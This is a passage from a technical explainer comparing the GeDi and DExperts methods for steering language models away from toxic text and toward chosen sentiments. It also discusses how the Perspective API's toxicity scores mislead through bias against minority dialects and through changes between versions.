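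In *Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in recurrent language models, which preceded today's transformers. They built generative classifiers in two ways. One was a single network that receives the label as an extra input, essentially the design of GeDi's guide. The other was a separate network for each class, as in DExperts. The table shows the percentage of texts each classifier labeled correctly after training on the full datasets, which contain 115,000 to 1.4 million texts.

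| Task | Discriminative | Generative, one network | Generative, one network per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 classes) | 92.1 | 90.6 | 90.7 |
| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 92.6 | 88.2 | 90.0 |
| Yelp reviews, number of stars | 59.6 | 52.7 | 51.9 |
| Yahoo questions, by subject (10 classes) | 73.7 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

The discriminative network performed best every time, and sharing one network among the classes made little difference. With 5 to 1,000 examples per class, the shared generative network did better than the discriminative one in almost all cases on every dataset except the news articles.

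The generative networks were also easier to extend to new topics. When Yogatama and colleagues trained the networks on the news topics one at a time, without returning to earlier ones, the discriminative network learned to predict the newest topic for every text, and its accuracy dropped to 40.5 percent. The shared generative network, whose language model they had trained on unlabeled text and then frozen, reached 90.2 percent.

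### What transformers changed

GeDi's guide is a transformer, the architecture behind GPT-2 and nearly all later language models. In *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025), Kasa, Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison with transformers of 1, 6 and 12 layers on nine datasets, training each from scratch on amounts of data ranging from 128 examples to the full set. With one layer, only the discriminative model improved much with more data. With 12 layers, the class-conditional language model beat the discriminative one when examples were scarce but lost its lead as they became plentiful. Because the generative advantage with little data appeared only in models that were large enough, there is reason not to make a guide as small as possible. GPT-2 Medium, the model that Krause and colleagues started from, has 24 layers and had already learned from a large amount of web text, so it falls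 in the favorable range.

Kasa and colleagues also measured calibration, or whether predictions made with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. The discriminative models were well calibrated at every dataset size. Calibration matters more for GeDi than for most uses of a classifier, because GeDi raises the probability itself to a high power. A 5 percent overestimate becomes a factor of 1.3 at ω = 5 and 4.3 at ω = 30.

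Results on robustness appear to conflict. Kasa and colleagues replaced tokens at random and recorded how much of the text they could corrupt before a model's score fell by a tenth. Among 12-layer models, the class-conditional language model reached that point at 29 percent of tokens and the discriminative one at 32 percent. When they deleted tokens instead, the figures were 38 and 51 percent. However, *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) found generative classifiers more robust. One of its tests used CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity, in which mentions of certain demographic groups are correlated with the toxic label. A discriminative classifier can lower its training error by relying on those mentions, which leaves little error to learn from, whereas a generative classifier also has to predict the rest of the comment.

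Across CivilComments, the generative classifier was 79.8 percent accurate and a standard discriminative one 90.6 percent. On each one's worst subgroup of comments, the generative classifier did better, with 61.4 percent against 53.3. The two studies tested different kinds of robustness, and the second seems more relevant to steering, because a base model rarely produces random tokens but often writes about subjects missing from the guide's training data. Even so, an error rate of one in five on familiar comments is high for a model meant to judge every word.

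In Kasa and colleagues' tests, the best classifier with 12 layers and plenty of data was a third kind, which learns to fill in hidden words and classifies a text by filling in the blank after "The label is". *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) calls such classifiers *pseudo-generative* because they do not model a proper joint distribution of text and label. Their accuracy would be of little use to GeDi, because they too have to read each candidate continuation separately.

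### Training the guide to write and to classify

Krause and colleagues kept the class-conditional language model and changed its training to make it a better classifier. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, has two parts. The generative loss $L_g$ is the usual one for a language model and measures how badly the guide predicts each token of a training text after the correct control code. The discriminative loss $L_d$ measures how badly it classifies:

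$$L_d = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(c_i \mid x^{(i)})$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th of $N$ training texts, $c_i$ is its true class, and the probability comes from the same length-averaged Bayes formula that GeDi uses while steering. To compute it, the guide has to read each training text after both codes. The scale $s$ appears only in this part of the loss. A weight λ between 0 and 1 combines the two:

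$$L = \lambda L_g + (1-\lambda) L_d$$

At λ = 1 the guide is trained only on $L_g$, so it is an ordinary class-conditional language model. Its loss on film reviews can be low even if its predictions barely depend on whether the code in front is "positive" or "negative", since most words are about equally likely in both kinds of review. $L_d$ penalizes a model whose predictions don't distinguish the codes. Lowering λ gives $L_d$ more weight, which makes the guide a more accurate classifier and makes text written under a code more likely to match it, but the guide also predicts words less well, so perplexity rises.

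Krause and colleagues had people evaluate the gain on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. This attribute is hard to control because it depends on the meaning of both sentences rather than on a characteristic vocabulary. The evaluators judged that 75.3 percent of the generated texts matched their label at λ = 1 and 81.8 percent at λ = 0.75, so a modest share of discriminative training removed about a quarter of the mismatches.

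The generative part cannot be dropped altogether. $L_d$ depends only on how the likelihoods under the two codes compare, so at λ = 0 a guide could classify perfectly while giving absurd probabilities to words under both. *CLSGen* (2026) reports a similar problem in large language models further trained only to classify. Their writing became meaningless as training went on, and after the eleventh pass through the data they had almost no ability to write. A guide does not have to write well, but GeDi uses its prediction for every word in the vocabulary, including the many that never followed a given phrase in the training data, and learning to predict text keeps those predictions reasonable.

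### New topics from a single word

For an attribute with two classes, such as positive and negative sentiment, the two codes are the names of the classes. Normalizing over ten topics this way would take ten passes at every step, so Krause and colleagues turned the choice among topics into a yes-or-no question. Each training text begins with a code for "true" or "false", followed by the name of a topic. An article about dinosaurs might appear once after "true" and "science" and once after "false" and "sports". The guide learns whether the topic name fits the text. Steering toward any topic then takes two passes at each step, one starting with "true" and one with "false", both followed by the name of that topic.

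They trained this guide on news articles from only four topics: world affairs, sports, business and science. Since the topic is now an ordinary word in the guide's input, a user can replace it with a word that wasn't a label in training, such as "climate". The guide learned that word in its earlier training on web text, and it learned from the four topics how a topic's name relates to an article's text. Krause and colleagues found that the guide could steer GPT-2 XL toward new topics, which they call *zero-shot* control. PPLM could also steer toward a new topic without further training, but it required a list of words for that topic.

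Earlier work on classification gave some reason to expect this. Yogatama and colleagues represented each class by a standard numerical encoding of its name, removed the labeled examples of one class from the training data, and tested whether a network could still recognize that class. Generative networks did substantially better than discriminative ones. A word that has several meanings, or that was rare in the guide's training data, would presumably work less well as a topic, and the method includes no warning for such words.

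### Film reviews and books

Krause and colleagues tested whether a guide can pass on an attribute, such as sentiment, without also passing on the topic of its training data. They trained class-conditional models on film reviews to control sentiment, then used the openings of book passages as prompts. When these models wrote the continuations themselves, 55 to 65 percent of the samples drifted into film reviews, compared with 2 to 16 percent when they only guided GPT-2 XL.

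The guide had the same weights and training data in both cases, so the difference must come from how the method used them. A class-conditional model that generates text on its own draws on everything it has learned about reviews, as CTRL does with its review codes. When the model is used as a guide, it contributes only the ratio between the probabilities it assigns under its two codes, and most of the subject matter cancels out in that ratio.

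The cancellation seems incomplete, given the remaining 2 to 16 percent. Some words, probably including "masterpiece", are both typical of film reviews and more frequent in one class than the other, and a ratio cannot separate the two properties. Steering toward positive text therefore makes such words more likely in a novel too. Once one appears, the base model itself is more likely to continue in the style of a review.

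### Toxicity and the texts that stopped too soon

For detoxification, the guide was trained on online comments labeled as toxic or non-toxic. Human raters scored the generated texts from 1 (least toxic) to 3 (most toxic). GPT-2 XL alone averaged 1.45, and the two versions of GeDi averaged 1.17 and 1.13. Measured from the scale's minimum of 1, that is a reduction of about 60 to 70 percent. An average can't distinguish a few very toxic texts from a larger number of mildly toxic ones, but this one is based on human judgment rather than another classifier.

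Krause and colleagues noticed that their guide was ending texts early. A language model finishes by producing a special end-of-text token, which GeDi scores like any other candidate. If most ways of continuing a sentence carry some risk of toxicity, stopping is the safest choice. Suppose the class probability for non-toxic text is 0.60 if the text ends now and 0.57 after any of the likely next words. At ω = 30, this small difference multiplies the odds of stopping by 4.7, and the same may happen again at the next token.

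A toxicity score would not reveal the fault. A guide that cuts texts short appears to work well, because shorter texts have fewer chances to contain an offensive word. Perplexity might not reveal it either, since the few words that remain can be fluent.

The remedy was to add a bias to the prior $P(c)$, so that the guide favors the non-toxic class by default. For instance, adding 2 to the log-odds raises the class probabilities from 0.60 and 0.57 to 0.917 and 0.907. At ω = 30, the odds of stopping then increase by a factor of only 1.4. The bias works because the strength of GeDi's effect depends on $1-p$. For ordinary text, $p$ is now close to 1 and the guide has little effect, but strong evidence of toxicity can still lower $p$ enough for the guide to steer the text. DExperts has no equivalent setting, because a prior would multiply every candidate's ratio by the same amount and cancel when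 the probabilities are rescaled.

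## How well does DExperts work, and how does it compare with GeDi?

Liu and colleagues first tested DExperts on toxicity, with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) as the base model. They trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 toxic online comments and the expert on about 1.4 million non-toxic ones. With each method, they generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They set α to 2 for DExperts, and for GeDi they used the guide model that its developers had released.

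### Toxicity

The three bottom rows differ only in the size of the expert and anti-expert, which made little difference to toxicity.

| | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Dist-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Non-toxic expert writing alone | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.83 |
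| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, small guides | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.2 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, medium guides | 0.307 | 0.125 | 32.5 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, large guides | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.84 |

GeDi lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability by more than half. DExperts lowered it by about three quarters, and its perplexity was much lower than GeDi's. If every prompt carried the same risk, these figures would mean that about 2.9 percent of GPT-2's individual continuations were toxic, compared with 1 percent with GeDi and 0.5 percent with DExperts.

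On its own, the non-toxic expert still produced toxic text for 46 percent of the prompts, even though it had learned only from non-toxic comments. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the contrast between the two small models. With only the anti-expert, DExperts still had a slightly lower toxicity probability than GeDi, but the text was less fluent and the 25 continuations of a prompt shared more phrases (Dist-3 fell from 0.85 to 0.73). Liu and colleagues attribute this to the weaker contrast between the base model and the anti-expert.

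People also compared pairs of continuations, one from DExperts and one from another method, on 120 of the prompts. Three raters judged each of the 960 pairs. They judged DExperts less toxic more often than GPT-2, PPLM, DAPT or GeDi. The margin over plain GPT-2 was 10 percentage points, and the raters found the two equally fluent. That margin looks small next to the figures in the table because those describe the worst of 25 continuations. In a random pair from a harmless prompt, usually neither continuation is toxic, and the raters could call a tie.

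A further test used GPT-3 Ada, which OpenAI offered only through an online service that returned the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens. The guides were the same GPT-2 models, and they could adjust the probabilities of only those 100 tokens. Toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111, about the same as with GPT-2. DExperts therefore works without the base model's weights or its full list of predictions.

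DExperts also needs little training data. Liu and colleagues trained pairs of guides on between 41,000 and 10 million tokens each and tested them on 1,000 prompts. The smallest set held about 650 comments, less than 0.4 percent of the toxic data in the main experiment, and training on it took about three minutes on one graphics processor. That was enough to lower average maximum toxicity to about GeDi's level, and more data lowered it further. This is one of the paper's more useful findings, because a group with its own definition of harmful text could plausibly label 650 comments by hand.

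Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the toxicity test with the released guides and the smallest GPT-2 as the base model, sampling one continuation per prompt. Without steering, 4.2 percent of continuations scored above 0.5, and with DExperts at α = 1.5 none did. The steered runs also had a penalty on repeated words that they do not list for the unsteered runs, so the guides may not account for the whole reduction. In a second test, with prompts from a collection of hateful statements that avoid slurs, 1.5 percent of the steered continuations were toxic, which Surana and colleagues interpret as a weakness of DExperts against implicit hate. However, they report no unsteered result for those prompts, and they allowed 30 tokens instead of 20, so the size of the weakness is unclear.

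### Sentiment

The sentiment test included prompts that make the task hard. Liu and colleagues took 100,000 sentence openings from web pages, let GPT-2 Large continue each one 25 times, and had a classifier label every continuation as positive or negative. From the results they built three sets:

- 5,000 neutral prompts, with 12 or 13 positive continuations
- 2,500 negative prompts, with none
- 2,500 positive prompts, with 24 or 25

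They then steered toward each sentiment, using neutral prompts and prompts with the opposite sentiment. The table gives the percentage of continuations with the intended sentiment.

| | Toward positive: neutral prompts | Toward positive: negative prompts | Toward negative: neutral prompts | Toward negative: positive prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 50.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.9 |
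| DAPT | 77.2 | 14.2 | 66.7 | 12.6 |
| GeDi | 86.0 | 26.8 | 91.3 | 60.4 |
| Matching expert writing alone | 79.8 | 43.8 | 75.7 | 38.3 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 60.7 | 4.4 | 66.0 | 6.3 |
| DExperts, large guides | 94.5 | 36.4 | 96.2 | 64.0 |

DExperts beat GeDi in all four columns, by 4 to 10 percentage points. Its text was also more fluent. DExperts had a perplexity of about 46 in both directions, while GeDi's was 58 when steering toward positive text and 84 when steering toward negative text.

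On negative prompts, the positive expert alone produced more positive text than DExperts did, but its perplexity was 64 because it turned whatever it was continuing into a film review. A model can therefore raise its sentiment score by changing the subject.

The anti-expert alone had little success on the difficult prompts. When DExperts only subtracted a negative model, just 4.43 percent of the continuations of negative prompts were positive. Part of the difference from the full pair may come from the settings, since Liu and colleagues used α = 2 for the anti-expert alone and α = 3.2 for the pair.

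Negative steering worked much better than positive steering. DExperts made 64 percent of continuations negative after positive prompts, but only 36 percent positive after negative prompts. Liu and colleagues suggest that it is easier to turn a positive prompt negative than the reverse, although readers may find the sudden change odd. For the prompt about trust in automation, DExperts at α = −3.2 continued with "bad thinking: automation will fail because its logic is incoherent". The choice of prompts may also have contributed a little to the difference, because a positive prompt could have one negative continuation among its 25, while a negative prompt could have no positive ones.

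GeDi shows the same asymmetry with different prompts and human judges. Krause and colleagues had people rate continuations of book passages from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive). GPT-2 XL alone scored 3.18. With the guide trained partly as a classifier, positive steering raised the score to 3.65 and negative steering lowered it to 1.98, so the downward shift was more than twice the upward one. Because two different steering formulas produced this asymmetry, it probably comes from the base models and the way stories and sentences develop.

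Human raters in Liu and colleagues' test also judged DExperts better than every other method at continuing negative prompts with positive text, and rated its output more fluent and more relevant to the prompt. When the task was to turn positive prompts negative, they preferred DExperts to GPT-2, CTRL, PPLM and DAPT in 62 to 78 percent of pairs. GeDi came close to DExperts on sentiment in this second task, but its text was much less fluent and was less relevant to the prompt.

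### How hard each method pushes

DExperts applies the same strength α at every step, while GeDi's effective strength is $\omega s(1-p)/t$. This formula comes from calculating how much GeDi's score for a candidate changes when the logarithm of the candidate's ratio $r_t$ rises by a small amount δ.

1. GeDi's log-odds for the wanted class are $\ell = \log\frac{P(c)}{P(\bar c)} + \frac{s}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} \log r_j$, so they rise by $s\delta/t$.
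2. The class probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$. The slope of $\log p$ with respect to $\ell$ is $1-p$, so $\log p$ rises by about $(1-p)\,s\delta/t$.
3. Raising $p$ to the power ω multiplies this by ω.

In DExperts, the same change raises the logarithm of the score by αδ, so α corresponds to the factor that multiplies δ in GeDi.

The next table applies the formula with $s = 1$ and ω = 30, the value used in the head-to-head test. The scale $s$ is learned during training, and a guide with $s = 3$ would triple every entry. In the toxicity test, every entry for DExperts would be 2.

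| Length of text, t | Text looks toxic, p = 0.1 | Undecided, p = 0.5 | Text looks harmless, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With these values, GeDi steers an undecided text more strongly than DExperts at the start, but more weakly from the eighth token on. If the count includes the prompt, which averages about 12 tokens in this test, GeDi's steering is already the weaker of the two at the first generated word.

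Suppose that the thirtieth token of a text that has seemed harmless so far ($p = 0.9$) could be a slur that is 1,000 times less likely under the non-toxic model than under the toxic one. At α = 2, DExperts divides the slur's odds against a neutral word by a million. In GeDi, the slur lowers the class probability from 0.90 to 0.88, and raising both to the thirtieth power only cuts its odds by about half. GeDi's filter can remove words outright, but it keeps any word that leaves the class probability above the threshold τ. In the head-to-head test τ was 0.8, so the filter would have kept the slur.

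GeDi also limits how much it can favor a candidate, whereas DExperts does not. Once the class probability has reached 0.9, a candidate that raises it further can gain at most a factor of $(1/0.9)^{30}$, or about 24, over one that leaves it unchanged.

### Was the comparison fair?

Liu and colleagues, who developed DExperts, took reasonable care when testing GeDi, using its released guides and recommended settings. They conclude that combining language models' predictions directly steers better than using those predictions to estimate class probabilities. But the two systems also differ in several other ways, which could explain the result.

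The biggest difference is in how the program picks words. Krause and colleagues used greedy decoding in all their experiments and added a *repetition penalty* to prevent loops. Their program sets the highest logit to 10 and then divides the logit of every word already used by 1.2. If the most likely next word has already appeared, its logit drops from 10 to 8.3, which cuts its odds against any new word by a factor of 5.3. Liu and colleagues needed 25 different continuations per prompt, so they sampled, but they kept the penalty for GeDi. Sampling rarely produces loops, so the penalty was hardly needed, and it discourages words such as "the" and "of" that English text often repeats. This probably accounts for some of GeDi's perplexity of 60. It would also explain why GeDi used the most varied words of any method in the toxicity test, with a Dist-1 of 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT-2.

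Sampling also sometimes picks the rare tokens that GeDi's filter lets through, which greedy decoding seldom does. In Krause and colleagues' toxicity experiment, where every model used greedy decoding and the same penalty, people rated the language of GeDi's two versions at 3.44 and 3.25 out of 4, and that of unsteered GPT-2 XL at 3.23. So GeDi does not always reduce fluency, and the fluency gap in the head-to-head test is weak evidence about the two formulas.

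GeDi's settings may also have affected its toxicity score. When Krause and colleagues added a prior to stop their partly discriminative guide from ending texts early, they also had to raise τ from 0.8 to 0.97 to keep the filter from letting toxic words through. Liu and colleagues list a τ of 0.8 and no prior. If they used that guide with its prior, the filter was too lenient. If they used it without the prior, the guide may have ended texts early, which would have understated GeDi's toxicity. If they instead used the guide trained only to predict text, 0.8 was the recommended value.

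The two toxicity guides were also trained on different collections of comments, and Liu and colleagues chose α after looking at the trade-off between toxicity and fluency, while GeDi ran on its default settings. DExperts had both lower toxicity and lower perplexity, so its advantage wasn't just the result of steering harder, which can make a comparison at one setting each misleading. Weakening GeDi's steering might have made its text more fluent, but would normally have made it more toxic.

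The choice of training reviews does not explain why DExperts did better than GeDi on sentiment. DExperts' guides and the classifier that scored the results were both trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of labeled film reviews, while GeDi's guide was trained on reviews from the film site IMDb. This seemed to favor DExperts, so Liu and colleagues retrained GeDi on the Stanford reviews. Its sentiment scores fell by 1 to 2 percent, so they reported results from the original guide.

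A cleaner experiment would use the same guide, truncation and sampling with both formulas. This is possible because GeDi's guide already gives the two predictions that DExperts needs. The existing results show that DExperts as released worked better than GeDi as released when sampling at normal temperature, but not how much of the advantage comes from using the ratio directly.

### Comparisons by other groups

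Many later papers list DExperts ahead of GeDi, but they often reuse the same experiment, so their agreement adds little evidence about which method is better. *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (2022) reprints Liu and colleagues' toxicity figures for both methods. In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) took most of their baseline results from earlier papers and rescored the toxicity of the old outputs. *Goodtriever* (2023) reran DExperts but rescored existing continuations from GeDi.

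Perspective API changes over time, so the original ranking might have depended on the version running in 2021. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the released continuations with a newer version in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. The scores changed, but DExperts and GeDi kept almost the same positions relative to each other and to GPT-2.

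Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) reran both methods in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* and found the reverse order. They steered GPT-2 Large with each method's default settings on three sets of prompts: 1,199 especially difficult ones from RealToxicityPrompts; 1,402 from AttaQ, a set of questions meant to provoke harmful answers; and 23,679 from BOLD, a collection of sentence openings from Wikipedia. They drew three continuations per prompt. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, followed by perplexity.

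| | Unsteered | DExperts | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts, difficult | 0.639 / 4.13 | 0.562 / 4.18 | 0.250 / 7.46 |
| AttaQ | 0.072 / 3.36 | 0.057 / 3.38 | 0.045 / 3.54 |
| BOLD | 0.014 / 4.80 | 0.008 / 4.90 | 0.006 / 4.89 |

On the difficult prompts, GeDi's toxic rate was less than half that of DExperts, but its perplexity was much higher. On the other two sets, where GPT-2 was rarely toxic even without steering, GeDi's toxic rate was only slightly lower than that of DExperts.

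The most likely reason for the reversal is the *temperature*, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Saglam and Kalogerias used 0.1, which makes a token that was twice as likely as another 1,024 times as likely, so sampling is close to greedy decoding. They found that another method that adjusts the output had almost no effect at this temperature because the distribution was so sharply peaked. The same may have happened to DExperts, whose perplexity barely differed from that of the unsteered model. GeDi's defaults come from experiments with greedy decoding. Each test used conditions that suited the method that won, so neither shows which method is better in general.

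Deng and Raffel's method, RAD, outperformed both GeDi and DExperts. It fine-tunes a small GPT-2 to rate unfinished texts from 0 to 1. At each step, it rates the text with each of the base model's top candidate tokens added, multiplies the rating by a strength β, and adds the result to that token's logit. On Saglam and Kalogerias's difficult prompts, RAD at β = 50 had a toxic rate of 0.120 and a perplexity of 5.50, both better than GeDi's. Deng and Raffel had found the same advantage over both GeDi and DExperts at normal temperature.

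*On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) compared DExperts with a faster relative of RAD across a range of steering strengths α. The relative of RAD, whose guide is trained to rate text, again gave a better balance of toxicity and fluency. The paper attributes this to the training objective, since the expert and anti-expert in DExperts learn to predict text rather than judge it. DExperts therefore shares the weakness of generative classifiers with GeDi.

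*Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) also tested DExperts on a newer base model, Mistral. Human raters scored the continuations of 50 prompts per task from 1 to 10. DExperts raised the score for avoiding toxicity from 6.48 to 7.22, a gain larger than the stated margin of 0.43. The score for positive sentiment rose only from 7.26 to 7.39, within its margin of 0.51, and fluency dropped from 7.60 to 6.84. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral scored higher on both tasks, with 7.86 and 8.11, when simply asked to continue the text in the desired way.

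## Does a lower toxicity score mean safer text?

Nearly every toxicity figure for GeDi and DExperts comes from Perspective API, a classifier that Google's Jigsaw launched in 2017 and that the New York Times and other publishers used to moderate comments. Human raters also judged the text from both methods to be less toxic. But a model can also lower its score by writing less about certain groups of people or less in their dialects, and audits found signs of both.

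### What the score measures

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Its Perspective classifier estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, not how offensive it is. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out that a score of 0.7 instead of 0.5 only means that the classifier is more certain. An obvious but mild insult can therefore score higher than a veiled threat.

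When a method makes toxic text rarer, a larger share of the texts that still score high are false alarms. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool, note that Jigsaw scaled the scores to a collection in which half the texts are toxic. There, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a text is toxic. Language models produce toxic text much less often. If 10 percent of a model's texts are toxic, Bayes' rule lowers the odds to 1 to 1, so half the texts with that score are false alarms. If detoxification then reduces the toxic share to 1 percent, about 92 percent of the texts with that score are false alarms.

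Perspective also makes more mistakes on text by or about some groups than others, partly because it scores a text without knowing who wrote it or to whom. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Later studies that Hartmann and colleagues review found that Perspective over-flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs but misses hatred expressed indirectly. Scores can also depend on the language, as when an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

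### How a guide learns the same bias

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to the labeled comments used to train classifiers and guides. Much online abuse targets minorities, so words that name them are more common in toxic comments. Labelers are also often unfamiliar with African-American English and mistake harmless comments written in it for toxic ones.

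A small language model trained on these comments learns both patterns, and they affect the steered text through the likelihood ratio. Suppose that in a neutral sentence, "gay" is a third as likely under the non-toxic expert as under the toxic anti-expert. At α = 2, DExperts would cut the odds of "gay" by a factor of nine relative to a word that is equally likely under both.

Xu and colleagues tested GeDi, PPLM, DAPT and a filter that kept the least toxic of ten outputs, all with GPT-2 Medium as the base model. They did not test DExperts, but its guides were trained on the same collection of comments as the audit's GeDi guide, so they probably have similar biases.

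The audit measured perplexity on tweets that people had written, whereas the earlier comparisons measured it on the models' own output. A high perplexity means the steered model would be unlikely to write such a tweet. The non-toxic tweets came in matched pairs, one in African-American English and one in what the paper calls White-Aligned English. Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on the African-American English versions. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's exponent ω, this ratio rose to almost 400. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

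The figure of 400 exaggerates what a reader would notice. Because ω is an exponent, even a slight penalty on each token makes perplexity grow exponentially as ω increases. At GeDi's default of 30, perplexity on the tweets was nearly infinite, so the main comparison used 0.3. GeDi can still write readable text at 30, because when it generates text it picks the words it favors instead of predicting words someone else wrote.

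A test with crowdworkers gives a better idea of the practical effect. They compared each method's continuations with plain GPT-2's on 50 prompts in African-American English and 50 in White-Aligned English. Every method produced less toxic text, but more than 80 percent of the raters found GeDi less on topic than GPT-2. Raters preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often when the prompt was in African-American English as when it was in White-Aligned English. Some of the general loss of quality probably arose because the guide was trained on comments but applied to tweets. The guide, based on GPT-2 Small, was also smaller than the one GeDi's developers used.

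### When readers disagree with the score

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind compared Perspective's scores with human judgments more directly. They tested PPLM, training-data filtering and output filtering on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, but did not test GeDi or DExperts. Combining the methods reduced toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.01. At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations per setting.

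Methods with lower average Perspective scores generally got lower average toxicity ratings from people too. Perspective is therefore reasonable for detecting large improvements. But after strong detoxification, people judged most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 to be harmless, as the Bayes' rule calculation would suggest. In the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2 percent of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

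That model had a toxicity probability of 0.17 on non-toxic prompts, compared with about 0.12 for DExperts in its own test. Many of the DExperts continuations scored as toxic may therefore also be false alarms. This makes small differences between good methods hard to interpret, because a method can improve its score by removing false alarms, for example by never mentioning gay people and so avoiding those that the word "gay" would cause.

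A test with tweets as prompts shows how much the two kinds of measurement can differ. Human ratings run from 0 (nobody found the continuation toxic) to 1 (everybody did).

| | Toxicity probability, African-American English | Toxicity probability, White-Aligned English | Human rating, African-American English | Human rating, White-Aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
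| Model with filtered training data | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to the continuations of African-American English prompts both before and after filtering, while human raters found no clear difference. With 100 samples per group and standard errors of up to 0.04, the human ratings could have missed a small gap, but they don't support the large gap in the automatic scores.

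Filtering the training data also made the model worse at predicting text, about as bad as an unfiltered model a third its size. The original model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered ones did worse on the sentences about female actors.

Perplexity can miss this kind of harm as well as exaggerate it. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) by no more than

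$$-\frac{1}{n}\ln \varepsilon$$

on a text of $n$ tokens. A filter could throw away 99 of every 100 texts about actresses and still raise perplexity on 100-token texts about them by less than 5 percent. A small change in perplexity therefore doesn't show that a method treats groups equally.

### Scores that change over time

Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly without numbering the versions, so the same text could receive different scores in different years. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts of RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, the number counted as toxic had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676. Some of the changes were clearly corrections. The prompt "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" had scored 0.84 in 2020 and now scored 0.11.

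The changes also affected published rankings. HELM, a benchmark run by Stanford researchers, listed toxicity results for 37 language models. Rescoring the same stored outputs less than six months after the benchmark's release changed the results of 13 models and the ranks of 24. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

DExperts and GeDi kept their order under the newer version, but comparisons between newly scored and previously published results are less reliable. The paper on UDDIA, a 2022 detoxification method, took its baseline scores from the DExperts paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything together, UDDIA's average maximum toxicity fell from 0.33 to 0.24, but it looked more toxic relative to the older methods than before, while DAPT looked less toxic relative to the others. Copying old baseline scores can therefore make a new method look better than it is.

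Researchers will soon be unable to repeat such a check, because Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but researchers will have to score new outputs with another tool.

### Human judges and custom guides

Liu and colleagues acknowledged that toxicity classifiers overestimate toxicity in text by or about minorities, so they added their human evaluation. It is good evidence that the lower toxicity of DExperts was not just an artifact of Perspective. However, the prompts were a random sample of non-toxic ones, not chosen to test dialects or mentions of minorities. Raters also judged whether continuations were on topic, which would catch an abrupt change of subject but probably not a slight tendency to avoid mentioning certain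 people.

Perspective may also not have been fully independent of the guides it was used to evaluate. Liu and colleagues trained the DExperts guides on comments that people had labeled, but the comments came from a competition organized by Jigsaw, which developed Perspective. The guides and Perspective therefore probably reflect the same notion of toxicity, including some of its mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues list DExperts among the methods that used Perspective's scores as training labels and then relied on Perspective for evaluation, but Liu and colleagues used the scores in training only to select documents for the DAPT baseline.

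A second response is to let people define harm for themselves. Liu and colleagues suggested customizing the anti-expert to different notions of harmful language, and hoped that later systems would adapt to users' experiences, for instance with reclaimed slurs. They succeeded with about 650 toxic comments, but these were a subset of the original dataset and kept its definition of toxicity. So few comments may not be enough to teach a guide to distinguish a reclaimed slur from an attack, because the same word would appear in both the expert's and the anti-expert's training text.

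### Steering against stereotypes

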